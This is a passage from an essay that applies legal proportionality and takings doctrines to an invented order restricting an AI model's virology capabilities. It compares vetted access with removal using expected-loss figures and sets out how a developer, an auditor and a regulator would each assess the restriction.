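Whether vetted access counts as a less restrictive means should depend on the estimated value of the protection lost by choosing it over removal, rather than on a fixed percentage. Vetted access is 90% as effective as removal but leaves 40% more risk, so the same gap can look small or large depending on which percentage is used. A rule that accepted every alternative above 90% effectiveness would also produce the same result for a €100 billion disaster as for one ten times larger. Choosing vetted access would mean one extra disaster every 2,500 years on average. It should therefore count as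 a less restrictive means if the disaster would cost €100 billion, but not if it would cost well over €600 billion.

### If the order was meant to favour a rival

Suppose a leaked email shows that the official behind the order had promised to keep the developer out of virology until a competitor's model was ready. Under the sole effects doctrine, the email is irrelevant. Under the police powers doctrine, the state could lose its exemption because the official did not act in good faith. The developer would still have to prove a serious loss.

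Under proportionality, the order fails at the first step if its real aim was to help the competitor. In *Beit Sourik*, the judges likewise said the commander could not build the barrier for political reasons, such as annexing land, but they found that his reasons concerned security. If the official wanted both to help the competitor and to improve safety, the court would also have to consider whether the regulator would have issued the same order without the promise.

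The email would help the developer less under *Penn Central*. Bonnitcha lists good faith and public purpose among the things American judges disregard when applying that test, so the developer would do better to bring a separate constitutional claim.

A cost-benefit test gives no weight to motive itself, but motive is a reason to recheck the figures. The official may have chosen experts who were likely to exaggerate the danger. The competitor's model may offer the same help, in which case some of the people who wanted to misuse the first model will switch to it. If exaggeration and switching reduce the expected benefit by more than 15%, the costs of removal exceed its benefits.

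The danger may be real even if the official was corrupt. If a court cancels the order and nothing replaces it, the yearly chance of disaster goes back to 0.5%, which means an expected loss of €500 million a year. Other officials should review the evidence quickly and, if it holds up, issue a new rule that also covers the competitor.

### A developer should set a limit on risk first

Bonnitcha rejects the loss-of-value test because it protects investors who lose money even when the state hasn't interfered with their rights. He argues that choosing among the other five approaches would require a theory of how far property should limit government. A developer, an auditor or a regulator can choose on narrower grounds: what it can observe, where its interests lie, and which mistakes would do the most damage.

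A developer knows its own costs and can test its model with and without a safeguard, but it knows much less about its rivals' models and what criminals are planning. Its incentives are also poor because it would bear the whole €340 million cost of removal, while other people would bear most of the losses from a €100 billion disaster. If it is free to weigh benefits against burdens, it can too easily reach the answer it wants.

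It should therefore decide on the highest risk it will accept, then choose the least burdensome measure that keeps the risk below that limit. It would choose vetted access if the limit were 0.15% a year, and removal if the limit were 0.12%. This applies proportionality's search for a less restrictive means by analogy.

The limit should be stricter for a model that people can download, since the developer can't recall the copies.

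The developer chooses the limit and may settle on 0.15% because its product already meets that figure. Publishing the limit before testing makes this harder, but a company that is losing customers can revise it later, so for the largest risks someone other than the developer has to set the limit.

### An auditor should measure effects on both sides

An auditor can read logs, repeat tests and check the sales records behind the claim of a €340 million loss, but is poorly placed to judge motives or decide how much lost research is acceptable in return for lower risk. The developer usually pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. False reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, because regulators and customers may rely on the report.

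A test of effects suits the auditor's job, provided it covers both the risk and the burden. The auditor should report how often testers defeat each safeguard and how much each safeguard burdens legitimate users, and leave others to weigh the risk against the burden. The auditor should check the burden as carefully as the risk, since a developer that opposes an order gains by exaggerating its losses.

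A sceptic could reply that auditors can't measure the effect that matters most, which is the restriction's effect on the chance of disaster. Testers may find that two out of a hundred fake laboratories get through the vetting, but they can't calculate a 0.14% yearly chance of disaster from that result alone. Precise figures for the parts that are easy to measure may make the whole assessment look more certain than it is. The auditor can limit this problem by reporting only what it measured and explaining which further assumptions a risk estimate would need, though someone still has to make those assumptions.

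### A regulator should use a staged test

A regulator can compare several developers, demand evidence and consult intelligence agencies, but it knows less than each company about that company's costs. The public will blame it for a disaster and will rarely notice a medicine that nobody developed, so it has reason to be too strict. Companies also lobby it for rules that hurt their competitors. Its mistakes affect a whole industry and the public.

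A staged test guards against more of these problems than a test of burden or purpose alone. The regulator should state its purpose, compare its preferred measure with at least one serious alternative, and work out what the stricter measure adds in benefit and burden. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that policy analysts already consider several distinct alternatives as standard professional practice, which has the same function as the legal search for a less restrictive means.

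A court reviewing the order should not defer to the regulator on everything. Bilchitz suggests that when the evidence is finely balanced, judges should give more weight to whichever side knows more about the point in dispute. In *Beit Sourik* the judges left the military merits of the route to the commander but assessed for themselves the harm to the villagers. Similarly, a court could accept the regulator's estimate that vetting leaves a risk of 0.14%, and still decide for itself whether the extra protection that removal provides justifies another €240 million of burden.

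The most serious problem with a staged test is that the regulator may not have the numbers it needs. In the invented case, the right choice depends on whether an engineered virus would cost more or less than €600 billion, and nobody knows whether it would cost €100 billion or €5 trillion. A developer with good lawyers and economists could dispute every estimate while the product stayed on sale. The expected loss from a year of argument without any restriction is €500 million, more than removal would cost the developer in that year.

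The regulator should therefore be able to act before it has finished the comparison. It could require vetted access immediately, set a date for review, and order removal later if better evidence suggests a much larger disaster. Compared with immediate removal, a year of vetted access adds a 1 in 2,500 chance of disaster. If the regulator already has good reason to expect that a disaster would cause losses in the trillions, that added risk may be too high, and it should start with removal.
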